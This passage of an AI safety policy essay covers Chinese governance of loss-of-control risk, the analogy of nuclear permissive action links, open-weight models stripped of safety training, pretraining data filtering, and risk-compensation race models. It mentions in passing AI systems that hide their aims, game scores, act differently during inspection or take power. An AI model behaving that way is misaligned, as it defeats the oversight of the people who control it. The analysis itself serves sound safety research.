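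In *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the standards committee TC260 sees signs that AI is beginning to improve itself, and calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of progress will escape human control. The committee also describes promoting innovation as the first priority.

President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI must always be under human control, according to Beijing Review's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). In the same speech he encouraged open-source AI. The two aims are hard to combine because a developer can't shut down a copy of a model that someone else has downloaded.

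Sheehan and Singer identify control over politically sensitive content as the main driver of China's binding AI rules so far, and the country's AI safety frameworks aren't binding. They also point out that an AI that escaped human control would escape the Communist Party's control too. The government has been quickest to enforce the rules that protect itself, which fits the division of measures by whom they protect.

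Belief in the danger is weaker than the official language suggests. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. An organisation with this view wants control in principle but would accept very little delay to get it.

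China is starting to issue more specific rules. In May 2026 its internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. According to The Straits Times, developers have to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over what their agents decide. Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments, but the government hasn't proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic has advocated.

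Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, describe a proposal for the US and China to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. At a summit in Washington that September, Presidents Xi and Trump agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Neither agreed to slow AI development, as Lee (2026) points out in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, and the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed American proposals for a slowdown as "fearmongering". Both governments acted like the developer in the racing model, which accepts safety measures as long as they hardly affect its chance of winning.

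### What companies have done

By early 2025, 17 Chinese companies had endorsed a set of safety commitments, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. DeepSeek was one, though it still hasn't published its own safety policy. Later issues of the newsletter, listed on Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, cover more concrete steps. ByteDance has set up a safety department, and the model GLM-5.3 was released in stages. Moonshot has restricted Kimi's help with hacking, and DeepSeek has worked on stopping its agents from reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly.

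DeepSeek's work is the clearest example of a measure that serves the system's owner, because an agent that games its score is also a bad product. The restrictions on Kimi mostly protect people other than its owner.

Protections against misuse seem to be advancing faster than these measures, the opposite of what we would expect if owners cared most about their own control. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* describes a Concordia AI platform that tracks 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Concordia AI's report for early 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating.

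One likely reason is that customers, journalists and regulators notice misuse. Another is that developers may have no good method of control to adopt. A company can install a filter against weapons requests and measure how many it blocks, but nobody has an equally reliable way to confirm that a capable system has no aims of its own. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave no company more than a C− for its plans to keep very advanced AI under control, and some doubted monitoring because "detection is not prevention". Chinese researchers are working on the problem too. For example, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (2026)* proposes protections against systems getting out of control and describes AI safety as a global public good.

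Slow progress on control is weak evidence that developers don't want it. The third premise requires cheap methods that work, and such methods may not exist yet for the most serious failures.

### Locks for nuclear weapons

The closest precedent for helping a rival keep control comes from nuclear weapons. A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that stops anyone without the code from setting off a nuclear weapon. American laboratories developed PALs around 1960, when the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe. Some of these weapons were mounted on allied countries' aircraft, with very few American guards. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered PALs for the weapons assigned to NATO forces.

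The United States also had a selfish reason to want locks on Soviet weapons, because a missile launched by a rogue Soviet officer would be just as destructive as one launched on orders from Moscow. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's top lawyer, described the American locks in a public speech in Michigan, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would copy them, though he didn't reveal the designs.

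Later American governments were less consistent. In the early 1970s the United States secretly advised France on its nuclear weapons, including their safety, as the political scientist Richard Ullman revealed in 1989. In the 1990s the Clinton administration reportedly turned down a Chinese request for help with PALs because helping might have revealed too much about American warheads. *The New York Times* reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million since 2001 on helping Pakistan to secure its weapons, but had decided that the law didn't allow it to share PALs. Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons.

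A developer could have the same suspicion about a free safety tool from a rival country. Publishing the code helps, since the developer's engineers can read it. A trained classifier is harder to trust, because nobody can rule out a backdoor by reading its weights.

Uptake has been mixed. The Soviet Union put coded locks on many of its weapons, but there is no good public evidence that McNaughton's speech was the reason, and Soviet leaders had their own reasons to worry about disobedient officers. Pakistan says it developed its own locks. Britain worked more closely with the United States than any other country, yet the BBC reported in 2007 that the Royal Air Force had armed its nuclear bombs with a key like one for a bicycle lock until it retired them in 1998.

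Even the United States may not have used all the locks on its nuclear weapons properly. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had for years kept the code for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros because commanders feared that a real code would delay a launch in wartime. The Air Force denies this. If Blair was right, commanders installed a safety measure and then disabled it to avoid a delay of perhaps a few minutes.

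Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who has compared the American decisions to share or withhold these locks, argues that the decisions depended largely on how complex the locks were. The Soviet Union could learn the basic idea from a speech. Later locks were so closely tied to a warhead's design that sharing them would have required long contact between weapons scientists, who might have given away other secrets. Sharing methods for controlling AI could pose the same problem if the methods depend on tacit knowledge or on details of how a company trains its best models.

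The parallel is limited because a PAL is easier to test than an alignment method. If a lock has a six-digit code and disables the weapon after ten wrong attempts, a thief who guesses at random has a 1 in 100,000 chance of opening it. Engineers can check that the lock works by entering wrong codes. Unlike a weapon, an AI system might try to get around its own controls and might behave differently during an inspection. A government that received a PAL could therefore be confident that it had gained control, but a developer that downloads an alignment method may only have gained a model that does well on tests.

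Another difference is that obedience makes an AI system more useful to its owner, while a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. But PALs can still make an arsenal more useful, because a government that trusts its locks can spread its weapons over more bases and keep them ready to fire. Some experts opposed giving PALs to new nuclear states for this reason.

### The danger of a well-controlled system

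The most serious objection to helping hostile developers is that it makes them more dangerous. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) present this as a dilemma in *Misalignment or misuse?*, which considers AI that surpasses humans at virtually every intellectual task. If such a system is misaligned, it may take power from humanity, because power is useful for almost any goal. If it is aligned, whoever controls it could use it to dominate everyone else. Poor alignment therefore offers some protection against misuse, since an owner can't use a system to establish a dictatorship if it doesn't follow instructions. They conclude that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although some approaches would not in principle.

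The usual reply is that an uncontrolled system may endanger everyone, including people who had nothing to do with building it. Whether this is a good enough reason to share control methods depends on how bad each outcome would be. Count the harm from losing control as 1 and the harm from deliberate misuse as $h$. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a hostile developer without good control methods has a 20% chance of losing control and a 10% chance of successful misuse, and that control methods change these to 5% and 30%. The methods reduce the expected harm if

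$$0.05 + 0.30h < 0.20 + 0.10h$$

which means that $h$ has to be below 0.75. If losing control would kill everyone and misuse would kill a million people, $h$ is tiny and sharing is clearly better. If misuse would mean a permanent world dictatorship, people will disagree about whether $h$ is above or below 0.75.

The reply also depends on how likely a misaligned system is to seek power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss the counterargument that a moderate amount of power may serve most goals as well as an extreme amount, especially since trying to overthrow humanity has downsides. They answer that this doesn't hold for open-ended goals, such as maximising something without limit, and that a sufficiently superior system might find a takeover easy. They consider the argument that misaligned systems would seek power credible but not yet established. Someone who finds it unconvincing should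 use a figure much lower than 20%, and would then have little reason to help a hostile developer with control.

Deterrence is another reason to prefer a system controlled by a hostile owner to one that nobody controls. A government has cities, trade and its own survival to lose, so other governments can threaten it or bargain with it. They might have nothing to threaten an uncontrolled system with. This argument is much weaker if the owner is a terrorist group that nobody can find.

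To reduce the risk of misuse, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend more robust models, external controls and, above all, good governance. External controls help against hostile customers by letting the developer monitor them, but they don't restrain a hostile developer, because the developer itself would receive the alerts.

The risks and benefits of sharing safety methods also depend on the method. A hostile developer can already make a model that follows instructions well most of the time, because companies need such models for their products and have published many of the techniques. Another paper on instruction-following would therefore only slightly reduce the risk of the developer losing control of its model. A reliable way to find a rare hidden aim would reduce that risk much more, and would add little to what the developer could do with an already obedient model. But if the developer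 had been holding a system back because it distrusted the system, finding no hidden aim could persuade it to proceed.

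## Whether safety training survives in open-weight models

A hostile developer can keep, for its own use, a version of its model that has no safeguards. If the model's weights are open, anyone who downloads them can have such a version too.

When a company runs a model on its own servers, the safety training stays in place for as long as the company wants, and filters and monitoring supplement it. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control at release. Each user can keep, weaken or remove the safety training, and the developer can't recall copies already downloaded. Removing the safety training is cheap and takes little skill. Free safety classifiers don't solve the problem, because users can leave them out.

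### How many altered copies there are

Most people who share altered models do so on Hugging Face. Researchers have tried in three studies to count the models there that lack safeguards.

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched model names, tags and descriptions for words such as "uncensored". Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, instead looked at what each model was derived from. A model's description often names its parent model and training data, and if both lack safeguards, the new model probably does too. The team trained a classifier on these links, then tested 84 of the models it had picked out and found that all of them lacked safeguards. The newest count, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), combined keyword searches with a search of known producers' accounts, and used GPT-5 to sort the results.

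| Study | Data up to | Entries found |
|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 |
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 12,360 |

The three studies counted different things, so the table is not a reliable measure of growth. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", which may have picked up models whose makers never altered the safety training. Lin and colleagues included models that never had safety training, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, which alone had 20 million downloads. 10a Labs found 3,471 separate altered models, and most of its other entries are compressed versions of these that run on ordinary computers. Nobody checked GPT-5's classifications by hand.

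Even by the highest count, altered models make up well under 1% of the more than 2 million models on Hugging Face. But they mostly comply with unsafe requests, as their makers intended. When Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and five originals, the altered models complied with 80.0% on average and the originals with 19.2%.

People are also making these altered models faster. 10a Labs found about 89 new ones a month until late 2025, when somebody released a free tool that automates the removal of safety training. With removal easier, the average rose to about 338 a month over the next four and a half months.

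### Who makes them and why

At least 1,055 accounts have published an altered model, and 61% of those published only one. A smaller group does most of the repackaging.

Many of the reasons people give for wanting models that don't refuse are fairly innocent. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studied discussions on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers. Users there complained about "paternalistic" filters and wanted models for horror stories and erotic role-play. They didn't worry much about misuse because they thought there would be bad actors with or without the models. The developer of one tool for removing safety training gave a political reason, telling NPR in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* that a very small set of companies decides what is acceptable. Security researchers and police also have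 uses for such models.

Software built on the altered models is better evidence of crime than forum posts are, because people planning fraud have little reason to discuss it on a forum. 10a Labs found 1,643 such applications on the code-sharing site GitHub and classed 25% as explicitly malicious, including tools for writing malware. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37%. NPR also reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack.

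Some of the demand for altered copies of open-weight models probably comes from over-refusal. A Vietnamese speaker who is tired of Gemma-3 refusing harmless questions might look for an altered copy without wanting anything dangerous. More accurate refusals would give such users less reason to switch.

### Whether most users keep the default

Download figures suggest that most people use models as the developer released them. The 8,608 entries that Sokhansanj found had 43.1 million downloads in total, while one unaltered model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. According to *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024), the ordinary chat version of Meta's Llama 2 had 627,494 monthly downloads in September 2024, and one "uncensored" version had 1,257, or 0.2% as many.

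Download counts are only loosely related to use, as with Inspect, but hosted services seem to favour unaltered models even more strongly. When Sokhansanj checked OpenRouter, which sells access to models from many providers, only one of its 529 models was altered.

Not all official versions have had safety training, however. Meta also publishes Llama 2 as a base model, which has only been pretrained, and that version was downloaded 881,362 times in the same month, more than the chat version. Many of the people who downloaded it presumably meant to train it further themselves, so adding any safeguards was up to them.

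The share of users who keep the default safety training also matters much less for deliberate misuse than for accidents. Suppose a million people use a model and 100 of them want help with a serious crime. If 99% of users keep the safety training, 10,000 don't, and all 100 of the people seeking help with a crime could be among them.

### Losing safety training by accident

A company that retrains an open-weight model can damage its safety training without meaning to. *SafeTune* (2026) reports that after a small Llama model was retrained on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors, its score on a medical test held steady, but its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. The model also began to answer questions about making illegal drugs.

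A developer that tests only whether the model has got better at its job won't notice that its safeguards have weakened. *SPQR* (2025) found that image generators retrained on harmless data often produced pictures of the same or better quality, but harmful images came back. Checking the training data for objectionable material may not help either. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes earlier research in which innocuous data partly removed the safeguards, and examples containing lists or mathematics tended to do the most damage.

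Retraining can reduce a larger model's safety more than a smaller one's. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, compared two Qwen3 models with versions that another developer had retrained for medicine. The safety score of the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 5.60 to 4.50, and the score of the 32-billion-parameter model fell by more.

Adapting a model doesn't always make it less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that three families of medical models were less safe than the models they were adapted from, while a fourth, UltraMedical, was consistently safer.

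These are mostly medical models, and experiments may not represent what people publish. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) therefore audited models that anyone can download. It compared eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B with Meta's safety-trained version and found an average safety loss of 4.9 points out of 100. One of the eight was Meta's base model, which had never had the safety training, and excluding it reduces the average loss to about 3.1 points. Four retrained versions of Qwen3-1.7B were slightly safer than the original on average, but did much worse on a measure of refusing harmless requests.

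I wouldn't give these averages much weight, because the researchers chose the models for variety and included some whose makers had weakened the safeguards on purpose. One of the weakened models lost only 1.9 points, so the tests may not be very sensitive for such small models. The differences between models are more informative. One retrained Llama lost 14 points and another gained 6, and a company can't tell from a model's description which kind it has downloaded.

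A developer may not know how many times people have changed an open-weight model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads on Hugging Face go to models that have gone through at least two rounds of changes.

Accidental losses of safety training are a good target for cheap tools, because the company never wanted to lose the protection. It can run a safety test before and after retraining, and it can sometimes repair the damage. The best repair in *SafeTune* took under five seconds and raised the medical model's refusal rate to 72.0%, recovering about half of what it had lost, with almost no effect on its medical ability. But a careless repair can do more harm than the retraining did, so the company has to test again afterward. In a separate run, a different method at full strength cut the refusal rate to 13.5% and ruined the model's medical ability as well.

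### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Safety post-training mostly teaches a model not to use certain knowledge. The knowledge is still there, so anyone who undoes the training can use it. A more durable approach is to remove dangerous material from the pretraining data, so that the model never learns it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with filtered data and some with unfiltered data. The filter has two stages. A simple program first searches for terms from a list, such as "pathogen", and passes any document with fewer than two of them, which clears about 92% of documents using almost no compute. A small language model then selects which of the rest to remove. In the strictest version, the researchers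 skipped this second stage and removed everything the first had flagged, including a lot of harmless biology.

The second stage needed only 0.83% as many calculations as training the model, but the whole filtering run took a much larger share of chip time. It occupied 80 H100 chips for a day and a half, which is 2,880 chip-hours, or about $7,200 at $2.50 per chip-hour. Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 chip-hours to train a model of the same size on the same amount of data, so filtering adds about 14% to chip time. Much of this is probably avoidable, because the first stage doesn't need expensive chips and a developer can reuse the filtered data for its next model.

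The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On questions about dangerous biology, they did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately, but somewhat better on ordinary multiple-choice questions.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous text. Filtering therefore protects against accidents as well as deliberate tampering.

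In absolute terms, 10,000 steps isn't much. Each attempt took about 17 hours on two chips, or about $140 at $4 an hour per chip. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 steps can easily run thousands more. They expect the main obstacle to be finding good training material. The team that produced the biology texts and questions for these experiments reported spending over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. Nobody has measured how much dangerous material an attacker would need.

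A user can also supply the missing knowledge without retraining the model. The filtered models answered questions well when the researchers gave them a relevant scientific abstract. Adding circuit breaking stopped this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained the model and gave it the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that somebody who can find the right documents could read them directly, so the model might add little. This is less reassuring for more capable models, which could combine information from many documents and explain the parts a novice didn't understand.

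Filtering also seems to work only for facts. In other studies, removing toxic text from pretraining data sometimes produced models that were easier to trick into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crime can develop without such documents. So a filter won't stop a model from deceiving its owner. Filtering would probably also be hard to use against hacking, because a good programming assistant needs much of the same knowledge.

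An indifferent developer has little commercial reason to filter training data, especially since a few biologists may notice that useful knowledge is missing. But a small company that builds on a filtered model gets the protection without doing any filtering itself, and removing that protection would take effort.

### Newer safeguards and tests

Methods for making a finished model forget dangerous knowledge still work less well than filtering. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best of them withstand only several hundred steps of hostile retraining. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) concludes that current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail against the full range of changes a user could make to the model.

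Comparing the methods is difficult because each research group has tended to choose its own attacks and measures, so a developer can pick an attack that its safeguard happens to survive. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common test and applies it to 21 open-weight models with nine kinds of tampering.

Some developers have started to use durable safeguards in their releases. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI used some of these techniques in its gpt-oss models. It also retrained the models to be as harmful as it could make them, and reported that they still didn't reach its threshold for high capability. This test is more useful than checking whether the released version refuses harmful requests, because it measures how harmful a determined user might make the model. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found that the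 technical reports for most leading open-weight models include no results from tampering tests.

A developer whose model fails such a test has to keep the weights private or remove the dangerous ability, and either way it may not attract the users it hoped to win with an open release.

### What platforms and licences can do

Hosting platforms can make altered models harder to find, but Hugging Face mostly waits for users to report a model. Only 16.5% of the models that Lin and colleagues identified carried Hugging Face's label for content unsuitable for all audiences, and the label doesn't prevent downloads.

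A platform that wanted to do more could start with a few accounts, since three accounts published 52% of the compressed copies that 10a Labs counted. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that copies of its models still circulate. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models they identified had spread to five other platforms. The toolmaker who spoke to NPR is also preparing in case platforms remove altered models.

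Making altered models harder to install may still deter casual users. 10a Labs found that the number of applications rose when altered models became easier to install, months before the number of models jumped. Of the applications it found, 43% mentioned Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, and 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. Which models Ollama offers in its library may therefore matter more than how many altered models exist online.

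A developer can use a licence to forbid users to remove a model's safeguards or use the model for crime. A company with customers and money to lose will probably comply, but an anonymous user has much less to fear. Lin and colleagues studied websites that run on models without safeguards and found that at least 25.5% of the open models these sites used were being used in violation of their licences.

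### Who benefits from a removable safeguard

A free safeguard that anyone can remove is still worth having, because most people never try to remove it. It protects a teenager who asks a homework app about self-harm, and a clinic that does not want its assistant to explain how to make drugs. Retraining the model can weaken the safeguard, so the clinic needs to test it again afterwards, and it has good reason to do so once it has been told about the problem. Even someone with a passing urge to do harm may give up if finding and installing another model takes an evening.

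A determined criminal will spend an evening removing a model's safety training, and can usually skip even that by using a copy someone else has already altered. Making the original safety training cheaper or better therefore does nothing to stop this person. Filtering the training data can, if the crime depends on rare knowledge that the criminal can't find elsewhere. For other crimes, the developer's last chance to prevent the misuse is before it publishes the weights.

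## Whether cheaper safety leads developers to take more risk

Developers who keep a safeguard in place can still lose some of its benefit if they take more risk because it makes their work safer. This is called risk compensation. For example, miners worked in gassier seams once they had safety lamps.

### Evidence from roads and race tracks

The idea is best known from car safety. In 1968 the United States introduced 29 safety standards for cars, covering features such as seat belts. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had responded by driving more aggressively, so the standards had no overall effect on road deaths. *Give PrEP a chance*, a paper on HIV prevention, notes that later work proved his results wrong.

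Evidence since then is mixed. For example, *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* reviews research on cyclists. One study found that men rode faster with a helmet on, but another found no effect on speed. A meta-analysis found that helmets reduced injuries, with little sign of any harmful effect.

Motor racing is a closer comparison for AI because a driver who holds back loses to one who doesn't. When NASCAR, which runs American stock-car racing, required head-and-neck restraints, serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared but accidents per race went up, according to a passage quoted in Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. The underlying study, Pope and Tollison's *Rubbin' Is Racin'* (2010), also found a higher risk to spectators and pit crews. Russell Sobel, another economist who studied NASCAR, concluded that safer cars still reduce total injuries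 because the extra recklessness cancels only part of the benefit, according to Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007).

So the drivers got most of the protection, and other people bore some of the new risk. An AI developer could also put risk on others if it used monitoring that protects its own computers to justify giving its agents more freedom elsewhere.

### The safety-performance tradeoff model

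*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical breakthrough that makes many AI systems much easier to align. Every company learns about it, yet a few years later the systems they deploy are as risky as before. In the model, a company can usually get more performance by accepting more risk. The breakthrough makes each level of performance safer, which also makes higher levels worth trying. Competition strengthens this incentive, because a company that uses the whole gain for safety may lose to one that uses it for performance.

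A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can cancel the entire gain. Suppose each unit of performance adds $k$ to the chance of a disaster, and a developer with performance $p$ earns $p$ unless there is a disaster, in which case it earns nothing. Its expected earnings are

$$p(1-kp)$$

which are highest when $kp=0.5$. The developer therefore chooses a 50% risk of disaster however small $k$ is, as long as it can keep increasing performance. If current technology limits performance to 10 units, the results are:

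| Added risk per unit of performance | Performance that maximises earnings | Risk at that performance | Risk if the developer ignores danger and always chooses 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 6.25 | 50% | 80% |
| 6 points | 8.3 | 50% | 60% |
| 4 points | 10 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 points | 10 | 20% | 20% |

The first improvement, from 8 points to 6, doesn't change the risk from the developer that weighs the danger, but it lowers the reckless developer's risk by 20 points. Modeling Cooperation, the research group that built the web app with Trager, reports the same pattern in the full model. It found that small safety advances may not help until companies reach the limit of performance, but that every advance after that lowers the risk. The group concludes that safety improvements may be most useful when companies aren't safety-conscious, since those companies are already at the limit.

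This favours lowering the alignment tax, because the least careful developers contribute most to the combined risk. It also makes sense outside the model, because a developer can relax only if it was holding back. An indifferent developer never held back to protect other people, so it has no reason to speed up when the danger to them shrinks. But it benefits from a safety advance only if something else, such as outside pressure, leads it to adopt the advance. A hostile developer that distrusts its own system, however, might go ahead if it could control the system better.

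It isn't obvious which real companies are at the limit. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over its behaviour in tests, so it was evidently holding back some performance. A better alignment method might have led it to release a more persistent model. xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 even though doing so broke the company's own rule on dishonesty. If xAI was holding back less performance than OpenAI, it would have kept more of the benefit of any method that made the model honest.

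Safety research can also move the limit. RLHF, for example, made language models both better behaved and more useful, which gave companies a better product to compete with. Modeling Cooperation acknowledges that such research would cause some risk compensation even among companies at the limit, though probably less than among companies far from it.

In the model, a safety advance can make the world more dangerous only if it works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins the competition. Modeling Cooperation considers both assumptions restrictive and such an increase in risk highly unlikely in practice.

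### When cheaper compute makes developers less safe

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study what happens when compute gets cheaper. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance, $X_p$, and safety, $X_s$. These produce

$$p = B X_p^{\beta}$$

$$s = A X_s^{\alpha} p^{-\theta}$$

Here $p$ is performance, and $s$ is the odds that the developer avoids a disaster, so $s=4$ means four to one, or an 80% chance. $A$ and $B$ measure how productive the developer is at safety and performance, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how strongly safety and performance respond to more compute. $\theta$ is the size of the alignment tax. A high $\theta$ means that a more capable system is much harder to make safe, while a negative $\theta$ means that performance makes safety easier, as it might if customers bought only self-driving cars that were both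 capable and safe.

A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, and then nobody gets the prize.

When compute gets cheaper, developers buy more of it for both purposes. The extra safety compute raises $s$, but the extra performance lowers it. If a developer multiplies both kinds of compute by $c$, its safety is multiplied by

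$$c^{\alpha-\theta\beta}$$

This is below 1 when $\theta$ is greater than $\alpha/\beta$, in which case the safety budget has to grow faster than the performance budget to keep the system as safe as it was.

For example, suppose $\alpha=\beta=0.5$ and $\theta=2$, and a developer quadruples both kinds of compute. Its performance doubles. The extra safety compute would double $s$ on its own, but doubling performance divides $s$ by $2^2=4$, so $s$ halves. If $s$ started at 4, the chance of avoiding a disaster falls from 80% to 67%. With two such developers, the chance that at least one causes a disaster rises from 36% to 56%. To keep $s$ at 4, each would have needed 16 times as much safety compute.

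This calculation keeps the split between safety and performance fixed, but real developers would adjust it. Jensen and colleagues allowed for this by computing each developer's best strategy numerically, and they found the same threshold when developers were identical. They tested many combinations of parameter values but didn't prove the result.

Nobody knows whether $\theta$ is above the threshold for the dangers that matter most. Canale's experiments were mildly encouraging for smaller models, but they are weak evidence about the largest models or a capable system that hides its aims.

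In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), giving each firm more resources always brings very advanced AI sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the risk depends on the size of the market.

### Helping the more careful developer

Jensen and colleagues find that giving cheap compute only to a careful developer can make AI development less safe overall. The careful developer gets ahead, and its rival takes fewer safety precautions to catch up. The careful developer may not be able to add enough safety of its own to make up for this.

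The outcome depends on how different the two developers are. Suppose the more careful one believes safety is expensive and the other thinks it is very easy. If only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, subsidising the more careful developer is better than subsidising the other. If it is only slightly more careful, subsidising it can make a disaster more likely. Jensen and colleagues also tried defining the careful developer as the one that would lose more in a disaster. In many cases it was then better to subsidise the less careful one, because it no longer had to skimp on safety to compete and its careful rival wasn't tempted to skimp much.

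A very large subsidy to one developer makes the race safe in this model, because no other developer can keep up and the winner can afford to spend heavily on safety. This result depends on the prize being fixed. A developer that also valued performance for its own sake might spend the subsidy on performance instead.

The danger also applies to safety tools, because any tool that saves money is partly a subsidy. In the earlier example, a free toolkit saved each developer $4 million, which the developer could spend on performance. Jensen's summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, suggests that attaching conditions would probably be much better, such as limiting a discount to developers that pass a safety audit.

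### How much of the gain disappears

Cheaper compute is not the same thing as cheaper safety. In this model, a better safety method corresponds to a higher $A$, meaning more safety from the same compute. Jensen and colleagues don't report what happens when $A$ rises for everyone, but their equations give an answer. Take two identical developers with $\alpha=\beta=0.5$ and $\theta=1$, and suppose that each would lose only the prize in a disaster, as an indifferent developer would. When both have chosen their best strategies, safety satisfies

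$$s^2(s-1)=2A^2$$

With $A=3$, $s$ is 3, and each developer uses half its compute for safety. If a breakthrough doubles $A$ to 6, each developer cuts safety to 36% of its compute, and $s$ rises to about 4.5 rather than the 6 it would reach if that share stayed at half. The chance that at least one developer causes a disaster falls from 44% to 33%, but it would have fallen to 27% without the cut. Risk compensation therefore cancels a bit over a third of the reduction in risk.

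Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gets a similar figure from a different model. Three developers race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Each puts half its compute into research on capabilities, the race takes 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Gan then makes safety research more productive and lets the developers choose a new speed:

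| Productivity of safety research | Compute spent on capabilities research | Risk at the old speed | Risk at the new speed | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50% | 75% | 75% | – |
| 1.25 times | 61% | 63% | 66% | 26% |
| 1.5 times | 78% | 51% | 59% | 34% |
| Twice | 95% | 32% | 44% | 29% |

In the last row, the developers spend 95% of their compute on capabilities research, the most the model allows, and the other 5% on safety. They can't speed up any further, so they lose a smaller share of the gain than in the row above.

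The two estimates agree partly by luck, because both rest on assumed numbers. Gan takes the 75% and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of competition so that developers choose to use half their compute for capabilities research. Developers in Gan's model also can't reduce their safety spending, while those in the previous calculation respond by doing so. Real developers could both move faster and spend less on safety, and might lose more of the gain than either calculation suggests.

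Despite this loss, doubling the productivity of safety research lowers the risk from 75% to 44% in Gan's results. A binding limit on how fast all three may go would lower it further, to 6%, even without any improvement in safety research.

The effect also depends on the kind of safety advance. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms whose technology is safe up to a threshold that rises steadily as safety research progresses. Going beyond the threshold risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If the threshold rises faster, restraint becomes easier to sustain, because a firm that stays within it can still improve its product quickly. But if going beyond the threshold becomes less dangerous, the firms have more reason to race. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an earlier model, in which firms can stop only once, for good. In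 that model, further development stops being worthwhile roughly when the extra profit no longer outweighs the extra risk of disaster, so a lower risk moves that point further out.

A method that lets developers build more capable systems without extra danger should therefore cause less trouble than one that makes a reckless project only slightly less likely to fail, though in practice one method may do both.

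### An experiment with a race

Modellers assume that people respond to incentives in a calculated way. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They recruited participants online and analysed the choices of 338, who played in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round, a player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more in that round. After five rounds, the game had a 20% chance of ending each round, and whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2.

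A winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

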